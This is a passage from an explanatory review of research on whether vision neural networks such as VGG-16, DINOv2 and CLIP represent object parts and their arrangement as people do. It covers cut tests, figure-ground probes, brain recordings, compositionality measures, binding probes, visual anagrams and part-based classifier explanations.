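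However, small differences in the part-sum test mean little. If the 21 pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.80 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.56 to 0.92. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the pairs all come from the same seven shapes.

### Why VGG-16 might fail

Jacob and colleagues found several human-like effects in VGG-16 with the same approach, so the failure does not simply mean that distances between activations are too crude to show any. For example, in the trained network, an object's activations are closer to those of its left-right mirror image than to those of its upside-down mirror image, and people also see the left-right pair as more alike.

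One possible cause is that VGG-16 is too sensitive to small details. Jacob and colleagues also tested large shapes made up of many small ones, such as a big circle of little squares. People notice a change in the large shape more easily than a change in the small ones. The trained VGG-16 was more sensitive to changes in the small shapes, while the untrained one resembled people. A bias towards details could produce a negative part processing index because a natural cut usually runs between inward corners and so removes them, while a cut elsewhere leaves them in place. If the network responds mainly to corners, the natural cut could change its response more. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

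The training task could also be responsible. Jacob and colleagues suggest that a division into parts might emerge in a network that has to recognise parts. Their results for faces show how much the task can matter. A face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque to people, but they hardly notice the change when the whole picture is upside down. VGG-16 showed a corresponding effect in some layers but lost it by the end of the network. In a network of the same design trained to recognise faces, the effect grew steadily across layers and stayed strong to the end.

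The evidence is also narrower than the firm conclusion suggests. All the networks were feedforward, meaning that information passes through the layers in only one direction, and all were trained to name objects. The description of the cut test mentions only three images, an intact shape and its two broken versions. The result also held in networks other than VGG-16, but that does not show that it would hold for other shapes.

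The pictures were also simple silhouettes, very different from the photographs on which the networks had trained. Jacob and colleagues reply that people respond sensibly to such pictures, often without having seen anything like them. This is a good reply if the question is whether VGG-16 is an accurate model of human vision. But the network could fail on silhouettes and still separate the wheels from the frame in a photograph of a bicycle, so the reply is weaker on whether it divides photographed objects into parts.

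Other evidence suggests that VGG-16 does hold information about parts in photographs. In their study of vehicle parts, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that clusters of its activations located bicycle wheels and saddles fairly well. The two results are compatible because a cluster can pick out the activations that respond to wheels and ignore the rest, whereas the distance between two images adds up every change in a layer, including changes unrelated to parts.

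### What later studies have tested

Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, extended the comparison to 32 networks, including vision transformers and networks trained with DINO. They tested 15 properties of human perception or of the brain's visual areas, but did not include either experiment on object parts.

Their results are a reason not to assume that transformers would fail as VGG-16 did. One of the 15 properties was Weber's law, by which people judge differences in proportion to size, so that lines of 1 and 2 centimetres are as easy to tell apart as lines of 2 and 4. Many convolutional networks trained on ImageNet followed this law, but none of the transformers trained on the same images did. For large shapes made of small ones, only transformers of the original design came close to the human preference for the overall shape. If VGG-16 fails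 on broken objects because it relies on details, these transformers might pass.

Even with the cut test added, this study might have missed an effect confined to the middle layers, like the one in VGG-16, because Rajesh and colleagues took nearly all their measurements from the second-to-last layer.

*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) is a public toolbox of images and code for testing networks on 30 findings from psychology. It provides material for a larger test than three pictures allow. Each object in this test consists of two shapes that touch at a single point, such as a circle and a triangle. The natural version moves the two shapes apart. The unnatural version keeps them in contact but cuts a piece off one and moves it away. The toolbox pairs six familiar shapes in every possible way and does the same with unfamiliar blobs, so researchers can check whether a network's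 result depends on recognising the shapes.

These images bring a new difficulty because the natural break doesn't cut through anything. If a square 60 pixels wide touches a circle on its left, moving the whole square 10 pixels to the right changes 600 pixels on its left side and 600 on its right. Cutting the square down the middle and moving only the right half by 10 pixels also changes 1,200 pixels, with 600 in the gap and 600 at the right edge. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would therefore give an index of 0. But the unnatural break adds two edges of 60 pixels each, while the natural one adds none. A network that responded only to the total length of edges in a picture would therefore get a positive index without dividing anything into parts. An untrained network would be a useful control, as it was for VGG-16.

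Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks, several of them transformers, on nine of the 30 findings, but not on the broken objects. Their main results use the layer with the largest effect in each network, and they warn that results often varied considerably between layers. Choosing the layer this way for broken objects could lead to a different conclusion from the one Jacob and colleagues reached with the last layer, so a convincing test would report every layer.

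There appears to be no published cut test on DINOv2 or any other vision transformer. The most direct comparison with human perception therefore covers only older convolutional networks, while most of the evidence that network features group by object part comes from self-supervised transformers.

### Telling which side is the object

The minima rule places part boundaries where an outline bends inward, so a network that followed it would need to register which side of the outline is the object (the figure) and which is the background (the ground). People tend to see the convex side, which bulges outward, as the figure. Two studies from 2026 show how transformers handle this distinction.

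*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests 25 transformers, including DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3. For each network, the researchers trained a linear probe on photographs to tell whether a patch belonged to the main object or the background. The probes correctly classified 96 to 98 per cent of patches in new photographs. The researchers then replaced the surfaces of the object and background with random textures or plain colours. Many probes lost little or no accuracy, so they must have relied largely on shape.

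To isolate convexity, the researchers made images of only two regions separated by a curve, again with random textures or colours. They applied the same probes without further training and scored the convex side as the correct choice of figure. Accuracy ranged from 56 to 73 per cent, and the larger of two DINOv2 models scored 68. Simple rules based on position or area scored 51 to 55 per cent, so most of the networks have a modest preference for the convex side. Being entirely surrounded by another region was a much stronger cue, with accuracies of 79 to 99 per cent.

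When the researchers trained new probes on the curve images, accuracy rose to between 88 and 98 per cent. The features therefore contain good information about which side is convex, but they link it only loosely to the distinction between object and background. The study has no human data on the same images, so it cannot show whether people's preference would be stronger. The images also contain no objects with parts, and a network could encode which way an outline bends without dividing the object there.

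Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, looked for the source of such a preference inside one network, BEiT. BEiT learned by filling in hidden patches of images, choosing each patch from a fixed set of visual codes. They showed it 10,000 darts, each shaped like a triangle with a notch in one side, and hid the patches that covered the notch. The network tended to complete the triangle.

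They traced part of this preference for convex shapes to a single attention head in the first layer. An attention head is a component through which patches exchange information. When the researchers reduced this head's output to 30 per cent of its normal strength, the network's predictions shifted towards keeping the notch.

This result could count for or against the idea that networks divide objects into the same parts that people do. The tip of the notch is a sharp inward bend, where the minima rule places a boundary. A network biased toward convex shapes might treat such a bend as a sign that two convex parts meet, or it might smooth the bend over, as BEiT did. But the notch was hidden from BEiT, so its output was a prediction about a missing area and does not show how it represents a visible inward bend.

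### Named parts in brain recordings

Search times are indirect evidence that people represent parts. *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components* (Jozwik, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2023) looked for parts in brain activity and tested whether networks could account for the same signals. The data came from 15 people who viewed 92 pictures of faces, bodies, animals and other objects. Magnetoencephalography, which measures the weak magnetic fields from brain activity, recorded their responses a thousand times a second.

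To describe each picture in human terms, the researchers had one group of people list the features and categories they saw, and a second group tick which of these descriptions applied to each picture. The final list had 82 labels for parts, such as "eye" and "wheel", along with labels for colours, textures, shapes and categories. The comparison used two versions of CORnet, a convolutional network modelled on the visual system of monkeys and trained to name objects. One was purely feedforward, and the other also had feedback loops within its layers.

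Brain signals, labels and activations are not directly comparable, so the researchers converted each into differences between pairs of pictures. For the label "wheel", two pictures differ by 1 if only one of them has a wheel, and by 0 otherwise. For a network layer, two pictures differ more when their activation patterns correlate less. The researchers then fitted weighted sums of these differences to the differences in brain activity, and tested the predictions on pictures left out of the fitting.

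They calculated how much of the variation in the brain signals each description explained beyond what the other did. For example, if labels and networks together explained 10 per cent of the variation and networks alone explained 6 per cent, the unique contribution of the labels would be 4 per cent.

In the early visual areas of the brain, the networks explained more than the labels, starting 66 milliseconds after a picture appeared. In the higher visual areas, the labels explained more, starting at 146 milliseconds. Of the four kinds of feature label, only parts explained any of the variation in these higher areas. They also made a unique contribution there, and the networks did not. Parts still contributed when the researchers added category labels such as "dog" to the comparison, so their success is unlikely to be fully explained by the fact that parts reveal the category, as a snout shows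 that something is an animal.

The study does not show where the brain places the boundary of a part, because a label records only that a picture contains an eye or a wheel. The comparison with colour, texture and shape also somewhat favours parts, which had 82 labels, while each of the others had only 10 to 15. Jozwik and colleagues leave open how much the number of labels affects the results.

The fitting was also less flexible for the networks than for the labels. It could give every part label its own weight, but it had only 26 weights for the networks, one for each layer at each step of processing. If a few units in a layer responded to eyes, the fitting could not give them more weight without giving more to every other unit in that layer. Earlier brain-imaging studies that Jozwik and colleagues cite suggest that this matters. In some of them, networks accounted well for the higher visual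 areas once researchers had recombined the networks' features to emphasise distinctions such as faces versus other things. The CORnet networks may therefore contain information about parts, but that information may make up too little of the total difference between pictures for the networks to match the brain. The same could be true of VGG-16 and the broken objects, because the part processing index also gives equal weight to every unit in a layer.

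## How networks combine and arrange parts

A person who knows the parts of a bicycle also knows how they fit together. The saddle sits above the frame, there is a wheel at each end, and a heap of the same parts is not a working bicycle. A network might detect every part but not how the parts are arranged. It might also recognise the whole bicycle without relying much on its parts.

### Is the whole built from its parts?

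A representation is compositional if the representation of a whole follows from those of its parts and the way they combine. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a general measure of this, called tree reconstruction error (TRE). The researcher first states what each input consists of, such as "round base plus wide shade" for a lamp. The method gives every part its own vector and combines the vectors by a chosen rule, such as addition. It then adjusts the part vectors until the combinations come as close as possible to the network's actual representations. The error that remains is

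TRE = (1/n) Σ δ(f(xᵢ), f̂(dᵢ)),

where f(xᵢ) is the network's representation of input i, dᵢ is the description of its parts, f̂(dᵢ) is the best reconstruction from the part vectors, δ is a measure of distance, and n is the number of inputs. The description can be a tree, because parts may have parts of their own. A TRE of zero means that the part vectors reproduce every representation exactly.

Suppose a network represents each of four lamps by a single number. A lamp with a round base gets 5 if its shade is wide and 3 if it is narrow, and a lamp with a square base gets 4 or 2. Assigning 3 to the round base, 2 to the square base, 2 to the wide shade and 0 to the narrow one gives exactly these totals, so the TRE is 0. If the network instead gave the last lamp a 6, no four values would produce all the totals, and the best ones would leave an average error of 1. The network's number for that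 lamp would then depend on the combination of a square base and a narrow shade, as well as on each part separately.

Making all the features ten times larger would make the TRE ten times larger too, so its raw value means little. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) therefore divides it by the TRE for random groupings of the same data. Choosing the rule is harder. Andreas points out that if every input has a unique description, some rule will always give a TRE of zero, because it can look up the right answer for each combination. The measure is informative only if the researcher restricts the rule in advance.

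In *Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations*, Purushottamdas, Nayak and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to a vision transformer trained to name objects. They split each photograph into a blurred version and three images of fine detail, which add up to the original. They passed the four images through the network separately, added the resulting vectors, and gave the sum to the network's own classifier. The classifier named the object correctly 13 per cent of the time, compared with 79.2 per cent for the original photographs. When they let the four vectors have different weights, accuracy rose to 77.5 per cent.

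The weights suggest that this is not strong evidence of composition. The blurred image had a weight of 2.02 and the others had weights between −0.18 and 0.43, so the combined vector came mostly from the blurred image. A slightly blurred photograph of a dog is still easy to recognise. Purushottamdas and colleagues do not report the accuracy for the blurred image alone, which would show how much the combination adds. When they split the images a second time, which blurs the main image further, the weighted sum reached only 51 per cent. They also split the images into blur and fine detail, rather than into parts of the object.

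In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what features a network needs for simple classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all the others. They proved that, under strict, idealised conditions, the features must be sums of one vector per concept, and changing different concepts must move the features in directions at right angles to each other. One condition is that the classifiers must give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they trained on.

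Uselis and colleagues fitted such sums to the features of CLIP, DINO and SigLIP (which, like CLIP, trains on images with captions). They then calculated R², the share of the variation in the features that the sums explain. In the lamp example, R² is 1 for the first set of numbers and 0.2 for the second. For the real networks, it was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Networks with a higher R² also did better on new combinations.

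The concepts in these tests were mostly properties such as shape, size, colour and position, so the results do not show whether a network represents a bicycle as wheels plus a frame. A plain sum would also represent a bicycle poorly, because it leaves out how the parts are arranged. A bicycle and a heap of bicycle parts would have the same vector. To tell them apart, a network must also encode where each part is, or change its representation of a part according to what surrounds it.

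That second solution conflicts with another idea of compositionality, in which an object should have the same representation in any surroundings. Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Compositionality to CNNs*, trained convolutional networks to keep an object's features the same when the rest of the picture was masked. The training required outlines of the objects, so the result doesn't show what networks learn from ordinary images.

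A network could also be compositional in how it carries out a task. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, trained networks on tasks that combine two simpler ones and searched for a subnetwork responsible for each. In many cases, removing one subnetwork hurt performance on one subtask but had little effect on the other. The visual subtasks concerned relations between shapes, such as whether one lies inside another. A network could divide a task this way without dividing objects into parts, such as a bicycle into wheels and a frame.

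### Which patches belong together

If two bicycles lean against each other, a network has to work out which wheels go with which frame before it can combine the parts correctly. Researchers call this binding. Some cognitive scientists have doubted that vision transformers can do it, because the architecture has no explicit mechanism for grouping features into objects.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this with a probe that takes the features x and y of two patches and estimates the probability that they lie on the same object:

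p = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b).

The matrices W₁ and W₂ reduce each feature to a shorter vector, and the formula multiplies the two vectors together. The term b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues trained the probe on photographs of scenes in which people had outlined the objects.

A probe can tell whether two patches are on the same bicycle more easily by multiplying their features than by adding them. Suppose one feature is +1 on one bicycle and −1 on the other. Multiplying the two patches' values gives +1 if they are on the same bicycle and −1 if they are not. Adding them gives 2 or −2 for the same bicycle and 0 for different ones, so no single cut-off separates the two cases. Li and colleagues found that multiplying worked much better than adding and took this as a clue to how the network stores the information, but a probe that only adds would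 struggle with this question for almost any form of storage.

The probe reached 90.2 per cent accuracy on the large version of DINOv2. Always answering "different" would score 72.6 per cent, because most pairs of patches lie on different objects. The probe could also separate objects of the same kind. In a test picture with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished the individual cars, while later layers increasingly grouped all the cars.

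To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues shuffled the component of the features that the probe relies on among the patches of each image. A system trained to outline individual objects from the features then did worse, with its average IoU falling from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent, and DINOv2's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Giving each patch the average component for its true object instead raised the IoU from 35.1 to 37.0 per cent. However, shuffling any informative component might worsen these results, and Li and colleagues say they have not established that performance on such tasks depends causally on binding.

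*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* provides a second test, in which 72 students judged whether two dots lay on the same object. They were right 90 per cent of the time. A small classifier learned the same task from a network's features at the two dots, using about 30,000 other examples. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for several networks next to results from the patch probe, all as percentages. MAE is a transformer that learned by reconstructing images with most of their patches hidden.

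| Network | Patch probe | Two-dot task |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Not tested | 91.9 |
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 89.0 |
| Transformers trained with labels | 84.2 | 70.6 to 72.2 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | Not tested |
| MAE | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Always answering "different" | 72.6 | 50.0 |

In both studies, DINO-type training produced the best features for this purpose, but the studies' results conflict for MAE and label-trained transformers. The choice of layer probably explains some of the difference. The patch probe used each network's best layer, whereas the two-dot task used the last layer. The label-trained transformer's best layer was well before the middle, but MAE's was even earlier, so the choice of layer cannot be the whole explanation. The two-dot study also used smaller networks and a different type of classifier.

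The two-dot study also tested whether networks could predict how long people took to respond. DINOv3 again did best, though it predicted less well than the noise in human responses allows. Across nine networks, the more alike a network's features were within an object than across its boundary, the better it predicted response times (rank correlation 0.95). Label-trained networks became about 8 to 18 percentage points more accurate on the two-dot task after further training to copy DINOv3's pattern of similarities between patches.

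Both studies are about whole objects, but the response times also reflect parts to some degree. People took longer when a boundary within the object separated the dots, or when the dots fell on parts with different textures. A network that predicts response times well may therefore also capture some of the divisions within objects. The study does not separate this effect from others, such as the distance between the dots or how narrow the object is.

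Binding also includes linking properties to the right objects. CLIP often fails to distinguish captions that swap two objects' properties, such as "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball", as if it treated each caption as an unordered list of words. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) shows that linear probes can recover which property belongs to which object from CLIP's image features alone, so the failure seems to arise when CLIP matches images with text. A network can therefore encode which properties belong to which objects without using that information in its answers.

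Some researchers instead build the grouping into the network. In slot attention, a small set of vectors called slots compete for image patches, and each slot comes to represent one region. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (2026) extends this to two levels. One version finds the objects first and then divides each into parts. This ties every part to its object, but the network must run the part-finding stage separately for each object. The other finds parts first and then assigns them to objects. Designers built the part level into these systems, so they are not evidence that ordinary training produces one.

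### Scrambled objects

A network can link a wheel and a saddle to the same bicycle without using their positions on it. Moving the parts around can test whether position matters. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) rearranged the pieces of six black silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. This preserved most of the local edges but disrupted the overall shape.

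Ten students who saw each picture for one second correctly named about 28 per cent of the scrambled objects, compared with 97 per cent of a set of intact ones. (The study's text also gives 23 per cent, but the results for the individual objects average 28.) VGG-19's top five answers included the right name for five of the six scrambled objects; the exception was a shirt, for which it answered "sweatshirt". Still, the network assigned the correct name about 2.3 times as much probability when the object was intact.

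The comparison is not quite even because the students wrote down whatever they thought they saw, whereas VGG-19 had five attempts to choose from a fixed list of 1,000 categories. One student reasonably described the scrambled violin as pieces of a broken guitar. People can evidently recognise some parts of a scrambled object without calling it by its usual name.

If VGG-19 does not use the arrangement of parts, it might be recognising the camel from its hump and legs, wherever they are, or from short stretches of edge that are too small to count as parts. A companion experiment favours the second explanation. Baker and colleagues kept the overall shape of the same six silhouettes but gave them saw-toothed edges. People still recognised 92 per cent of them in one second. VGG-19 did not have the right answer in its top five for any of them, although parts such as the hump were still present.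 However, the teeth may have added misleading evidence as well as removing useful edges. The network often labelled the silhouettes as curly-haired dogs, as if the jagged outline were fur.

Six pictures and one network are a small basis for a general claim. Baker and Elder (2022) followed up with a more controlled change in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*. They cut a silhouette in two along a horizontal line, flipped one half horizontally, and rejoined the halves, which changed how the halves were arranged but kept the shape of each. York University, where Elder works, calls the resulting pictures "Frankensteins". A Frankenstein bear might have its head facing left and its legs facing right.

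Biscione and colleagues, who include a version of this test in their MindSet toolbox, say that the change greatly reduces people's accuracy but typically has little effect on networks' accuracy. Baker and Elder also tested networks whose training or design was meant to be more brain-like. AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022) reports that these modifications did not make the networks sensitive to configuration, and that no network accurately predicted people's judgements trial by trial. Elder suggests that networks would need to train on a wider range of tasks than naming objects.

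MindSet also contains a test that compares moving a part so that its relation to another part changes, for example from above it to below it, with moving it so that the relation stays the same. Biscione and colleagues note that people are much more sensitive to the change in relation, while earlier studies commonly found networks insensitive to it, even after explicit training on such relations.

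### The same pieces, a different animal

All these experiments test whether a network fails to respond to a change that people notice. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether a network can recognise an object when only the arrangement of the picture reveals what it is. They made pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces show, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

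The pictures came from an image generator, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a description. At every step, the generator made two estimates of the noise, one for the picture as a wolf and one for the rearranged picture as an elephant. The method put the second estimate back into the original order, combined it with the first, and used the result to update the picture, so the finished pieces worked in both arrangements. Every picture had the same black-paint texture, so surface appearance did little to reveal what it showed.

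The 72 pairs of pictures show nine kinds of animal. A network's configural shape score is the percentage of pairs in which it labels both pictures correctly. Guessing would give about 1 per cent. A network that relied only on which pieces are present would give the same answer to both pictures and score zero.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks, and their scores varied widely. A transformer trained with labels scored 23.6 per cent, while SigLIP, which uses a transformer of the same size, scored 77.8 per cent, although the two were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs. The base-sized DINOv2 scored 61.1 per cent, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained with labels, scored 16.7 per cent. The best networks approached the human score. A larger set of 1,440 pairs gave nearly the same ranking.

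Training methods that discourage networks from relying on texture made little difference to the configural shape score. One such method repaints the training images in random styles, so that texture no longer reveals the object. Networks trained this way classify images by shape more often when shape and texture conflict, but the training evidently does not teach them how the pieces of a shape fit together.

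A network might score well using only the seams, where different pieces touch in each arrangement. To check this, Doshi and colleagues tested BagNets, convolutional networks that combine information only within windows at most 33 pixels wide. The pieces were 64 pixels wide, so each window could cover a seam but little beyond it. None of the BagNets scored above 5.5 per cent.

They also restricted attention in a middle layer of DINOv2. The score fell sharply when each patch could receive information only from patches one or two steps away, but barely changed when it could receive information only from more distant patches. The label-trained transformer depended less on distant patches.

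A comparison of features supports this. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another network trained with captions, two pictures made from the same pieces had more similar features than two pictures of the same animal made from different pieces. By the last layers, pictures of the same animal were more similar, and sharing pieces no longer made any difference. In every layer of ResNet-50, shared pieces had the most effect on similarity.

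Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *When Models See Wholes*, examined the internal representations of the networks with high scores. These networks retain information about each patch's position into their deeper layers, and distant patches change how they represent what each patch shows. A piece that forms an ear in one arrangement and part of a trunk in the other needs a different representation in each. Stone and colleagues trained for nearly the opposite, that an object's surroundings should leave its features unchanged.

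The result about position can be reconciled with Li and colleagues' finding that a patch's position becomes harder to read from DINOv2's features in deeper layers. Information about position can decline through a network and still last longer than it does in networks with low scores.

### Why the tests disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from testing different networks. VGG-19, which was insensitive to Baker's scrambling, is a convolutional network trained to name objects, and similar networks also did poorly on the anagrams. The anagram results show that some other trained vision networks are sensitive to arrangement.

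It is less clear which difference between the networks is responsible. Doshi and colleagues credit training that requires local and global information to agree. DINOv2, for example, learns to match its outputs for small crops with its outputs for crops that show much more of the image. Matching an image to its caption may also require combining distant parts of the image, because a caption describes a whole scene. They think that reconstructing hidden pixels, as MAE does, is not enough by itself.

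But a network's design also affects how much it uses arrangement. The label-trained transformer encodes the absolute position of each patch, and it scored 23.6 per cent. Versions that instead encode the positions of patches relative to one another scored between 38.9 and 52.8 per cent. These versions also trained with labels, so a network can make considerable use of arrangement without captions or self-supervision. DINOv2 and SigLIP also trained on far more images than many of the label-trained networks, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the additional images.

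Low scores are also hard to interpret by themselves. The label-trained transformer got both pictures right in about 24 per cent of pairs, which is what a network would score if it named each picture correctly 49 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Such a network might be fairly sensitive to arrangement but bad at recognising animals in black paint. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring networks can recognise single anagram pictures. This shows that the texture does not prevent recognition entirely, but these networks may still be worse at recognising the paintings than a network that has seen many captioned paintings.

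The tests also differ in what they rearrange. Baker and colleagues moved recognisable pieces of an object, such as the parts of a violin, and Baker and Elder kept each half of an animal intact. The anagrams move square pieces that cut across the animal's parts, so rearranging them breaks up one set of parts and forms another. For example, an elephant's trunk may run through three squares that are far apart in the wolf picture, where they belong to a leg, an ear and the back.

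A network could still pass the anagram test without representing how an animal's parts are arranged. It could combine neighbouring squares into a trunk and two large ears, and classify the image as an elephant wherever those parts appeared. It would need to connect patches only across the length of a part. The BagNet result does not rule this out, because a trunk can be much longer than 33 pixels. The attention experiment does not rule it out either, because two patches in DINOv2 span only 28 pixels. Doshi and colleagues say that their test concerns the configuration of whole objects and does not directly examine how objects are composed of parts.

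The same network could then pass the anagram test and fail on Frankensteins, where each half still contains its parts. Doshi and colleagues criticise the Frankenstein test because flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and because black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration. These are good reasons to improve the pictures, but the test has the advantage of leaving most parts whole.

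A better test of arrangement would use objects that have the same parts and differ only in where those parts are placed. A mug and a bucket can both consist of a round container and a curved handle, with the handle on the side of the mug and over the top of the bucket. If the containers and handles are identical, a network that tells the two objects apart must be using the relation between the parts. People could take the same test.

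## Whether decisions depend on the parts

A bicycle classifier that relies on the road can encode the wheels accurately without using them in its decision. Suppose its final features include w for wheels and r for road, and its score for "bicycle" is 0w + 3r. If both features start at 1, painting the wheels out of the photograph reduces w to 0 but leaves the score at 3. Painting out only the road reduces r to 0, which lowers the score to 0.

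To test whether a network's decision depends on a part, researchers change that part in the picture and watch the output. Switching off the network's filters, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did, does not settle the question. Researchers can remove the part by painting over it, replace it with pixels from an unrelated picture, or swap it for the same part of another kind of object. Any edit disturbs the picture somewhat, so a good test also includes an edit of the same shape elsewhere and compares the two effects. Even with this comparison, removing a part that matters may change nothing, because the other parts may be enough for the right answer. A swap is more sensitive because it adds evidence for a different answer.

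### A scorecard for school buses

*AtomEx* summarises the decisions of a trained classifier as a short card of points. The classifier is a vision transformer that learned from ImageNet labels, and the method leaves it unchanged. It handles one class at a time, such as "school bus":

1. It collects patch features from just before the classifier's last layer. Sixteen slightly shifted copies of each photograph give a fine grid of 56 by 56 positions.
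2. It assigns each position to the nearest of 20 reference vectors. Ten of the resulting groups can count towards the decision, and the other ten absorb the rest of the picture.
3. A small network receives only the maps of the first ten groups and learns to reproduce the classifier's yes or no. This training also adjusts the reference vectors, and a penalty on borders favours compact groups.
4. The method then fixes the groups and replaces the small network with a card.

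On the card, group k earns pₖ points if the share of the picture it covers, aₖ, exceeds a threshold mₖ. The answer is yes if

Σ pₖ [aₖ > mₖ] ≥ T,

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

The school-bus card has six groups, which the researchers named after looking at them: roof signs and lights, rows of windows, yellow panels, wheels, dark glass, and the road beneath the bus. A picture needs 5 points to pass. Roof signs and yellow panels add 4 points each, while wheels and dark glass, which many vehicles have, add 2 each. One school bus scores 14 and passes. An ambulance fails with 2 points for its wheels, because its dark glass covers too little of the picture to count. A minibus with enough wheel and dark glass area to count for both scores 4 and fails too. The card is wrong about a fire engine, which scores 8 for windows, dark glass and wheels although the classifier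 does not label it a school bus.

The card includes a group for the road, which isn't part of a bus, and 98 per cent of that group's area lay outside every part that annotators had outlined. A sizeable piece of the group appeared in only 6 of 49 bus pictures, so the road probably determines few of the classifier's answers. Its presence on the card also doesn't prove that the classifier uses it, because the method finds regions that predict the classifier's answers, and a road could predict them just by appearing where buses do.

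The cards predict those answers well on ordinary test images. The average of a card's agreement rates with the classifier on pictures it accepts and on pictures it rejects was 99.0 per cent for beagles, school buses and valleys, and 98.4 per cent for twenty randomly chosen classes. But most of the rejected pictures show something unrelated to the class. On pictures from the five most similar classes, the cards rejected only 62 per cent of those that the classifier rejected. The beagle card rejected only 16 per cent, so it usually can't tell a beagle from a basset hound. In a small user study, people who had studied a card and six worked examples correctly predicted the classifier's answer for 60.4 per cent of new photographs, where guessing would give 50.

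The groups match the annotated parts only weakly, with an NMI of 11.6 for beagles and 9.6 for school buses, out of 100. These scores are 12 to 17 times those for outlines shifted to random positions. Outlines from a different picture of the same class scored as low as the shifted ones, so the match isn't just due to heads usually being near the top. But the groups divide the beagle differently from the annotators. Three groups lie mostly in the head, where the card distinguishes the top of the head, the muzzle and face, and the ears. No group covers the tail. Retraining from other random starting values also divided the beagle somewhat differently, but hardly changed the school-bus groups.

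The researchers say their results do not show that they have recovered the classifier's causal mechanism, and their edits support this caution. They replaced the pixels of one favourable group with pixels from another picture and measured the change in the classifier's margin, which is the score for the class minus the highest competing score. For beagles, the margin fell by 0.99 on average, compared with 0.42 when they replaced a region of the same shape elsewhere. For school buses, the figures were 1.20 and 0.54. The groups therefore tend to cover regions that matter to the classifier. But deleting one group changed the classifier's answer in 8.1 per cent of the beagle edits and 6.5 per cent of the bus edits, and the card's result also changed in only 2.4 and 10.1 per cent of those cases, respectively. A bus with 14 points can lose any one group and still pass, so the card treats the groups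 as more interchangeable than the classifier does.

The card and the classifier also respond differently to the opposite edit. Pasting a favourable bus group into a picture of something else changed the card's answer 14.1 per cent of the time and the classifier's answer 0.2 per cent of the time. A piece of a bus can be enough for the card, but the classifier evidently needs more.

### Evidence from other parts

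A transformer's late features mix information from different patches, so any explanation based on them can credit one part with evidence that came from another. Editing the picture avoids this problem. Suppose the feature of a patch on a bird's tail contributes 5 units of evidence for "cardinal", of which 1 comes from the tail and 4 from the red head. An explanation based on that feature would credit the tail with all 5, but painting the tail grey in the picture would remove only 1.

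Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured how much the features of one part contain information about other parts in frozen networks. They averaged the patch features over each part of a bird or face and trained linear classifiers to predict attributes, such as wing colour, from each part's average. If features described only their own part, the wing's average should predict wing colour much better than the head's. With DINOv2, predictions from the correct part were better than those from other parts by only 3.2 percentage points of mean average precision on birds and 1.8 on faces.

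A small gap might arise simply because the colour of a bird's wings can often be predicted from the colour of its head. The test was therefore repeated with all exchange of information between the parts blocked. The gap rose to 6.2 points on birds and 26.5 on faces. The increase is much larger on faces, probably because attributes like a hat and a smile have little to do with each other, so the hat can be predicted from the mouth only when features are mixed. DINO, DINOv3, CLIP and MAE gave similar results.

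This is consistent with the good clustering results for DINOv2, because a feature can clearly indicate that its patch lies on a wing and also carry information about the head. A classifier that uses such a "wing" feature may therefore be relying on the head and not on the wing.

*Keeping Parts Honest* shows that classifiers use information that passes between image regions. It tested five classifiers designed to explain their answers through image regions, and made each one process every region separately, with no information from the others. On birds, PDiscoFormer's accuracy fell from 88.8 to 55.9 per cent. The accuracy of ProtoViT, which compares small groups of patches with stored examples, fell from 82.5 to 0.7 per cent, close to chance for 200 species.

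Part of the loss arises because the classifiers had never processed isolated regions. After the researchers retrained PDiscoFormer's last layers on such regions, it recovered to 85.1 per cent, so its parts contain most of the information needed, even though the original classifier also used other regions. ProtoViT recovered only to 15.4 per cent. The researchers warn against treating the size of the drop as a measure of how much of a decision comes from outside the parts.

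In a more direct test, the researchers replaced a part's pixels with the average colour. The five classifiers still assigned that part 66 to 86 per cent of its original evidence. Only a patch of flat colour was left, so hardly any of that evidence can have come from the part itself.

### Swapping the parts of birds

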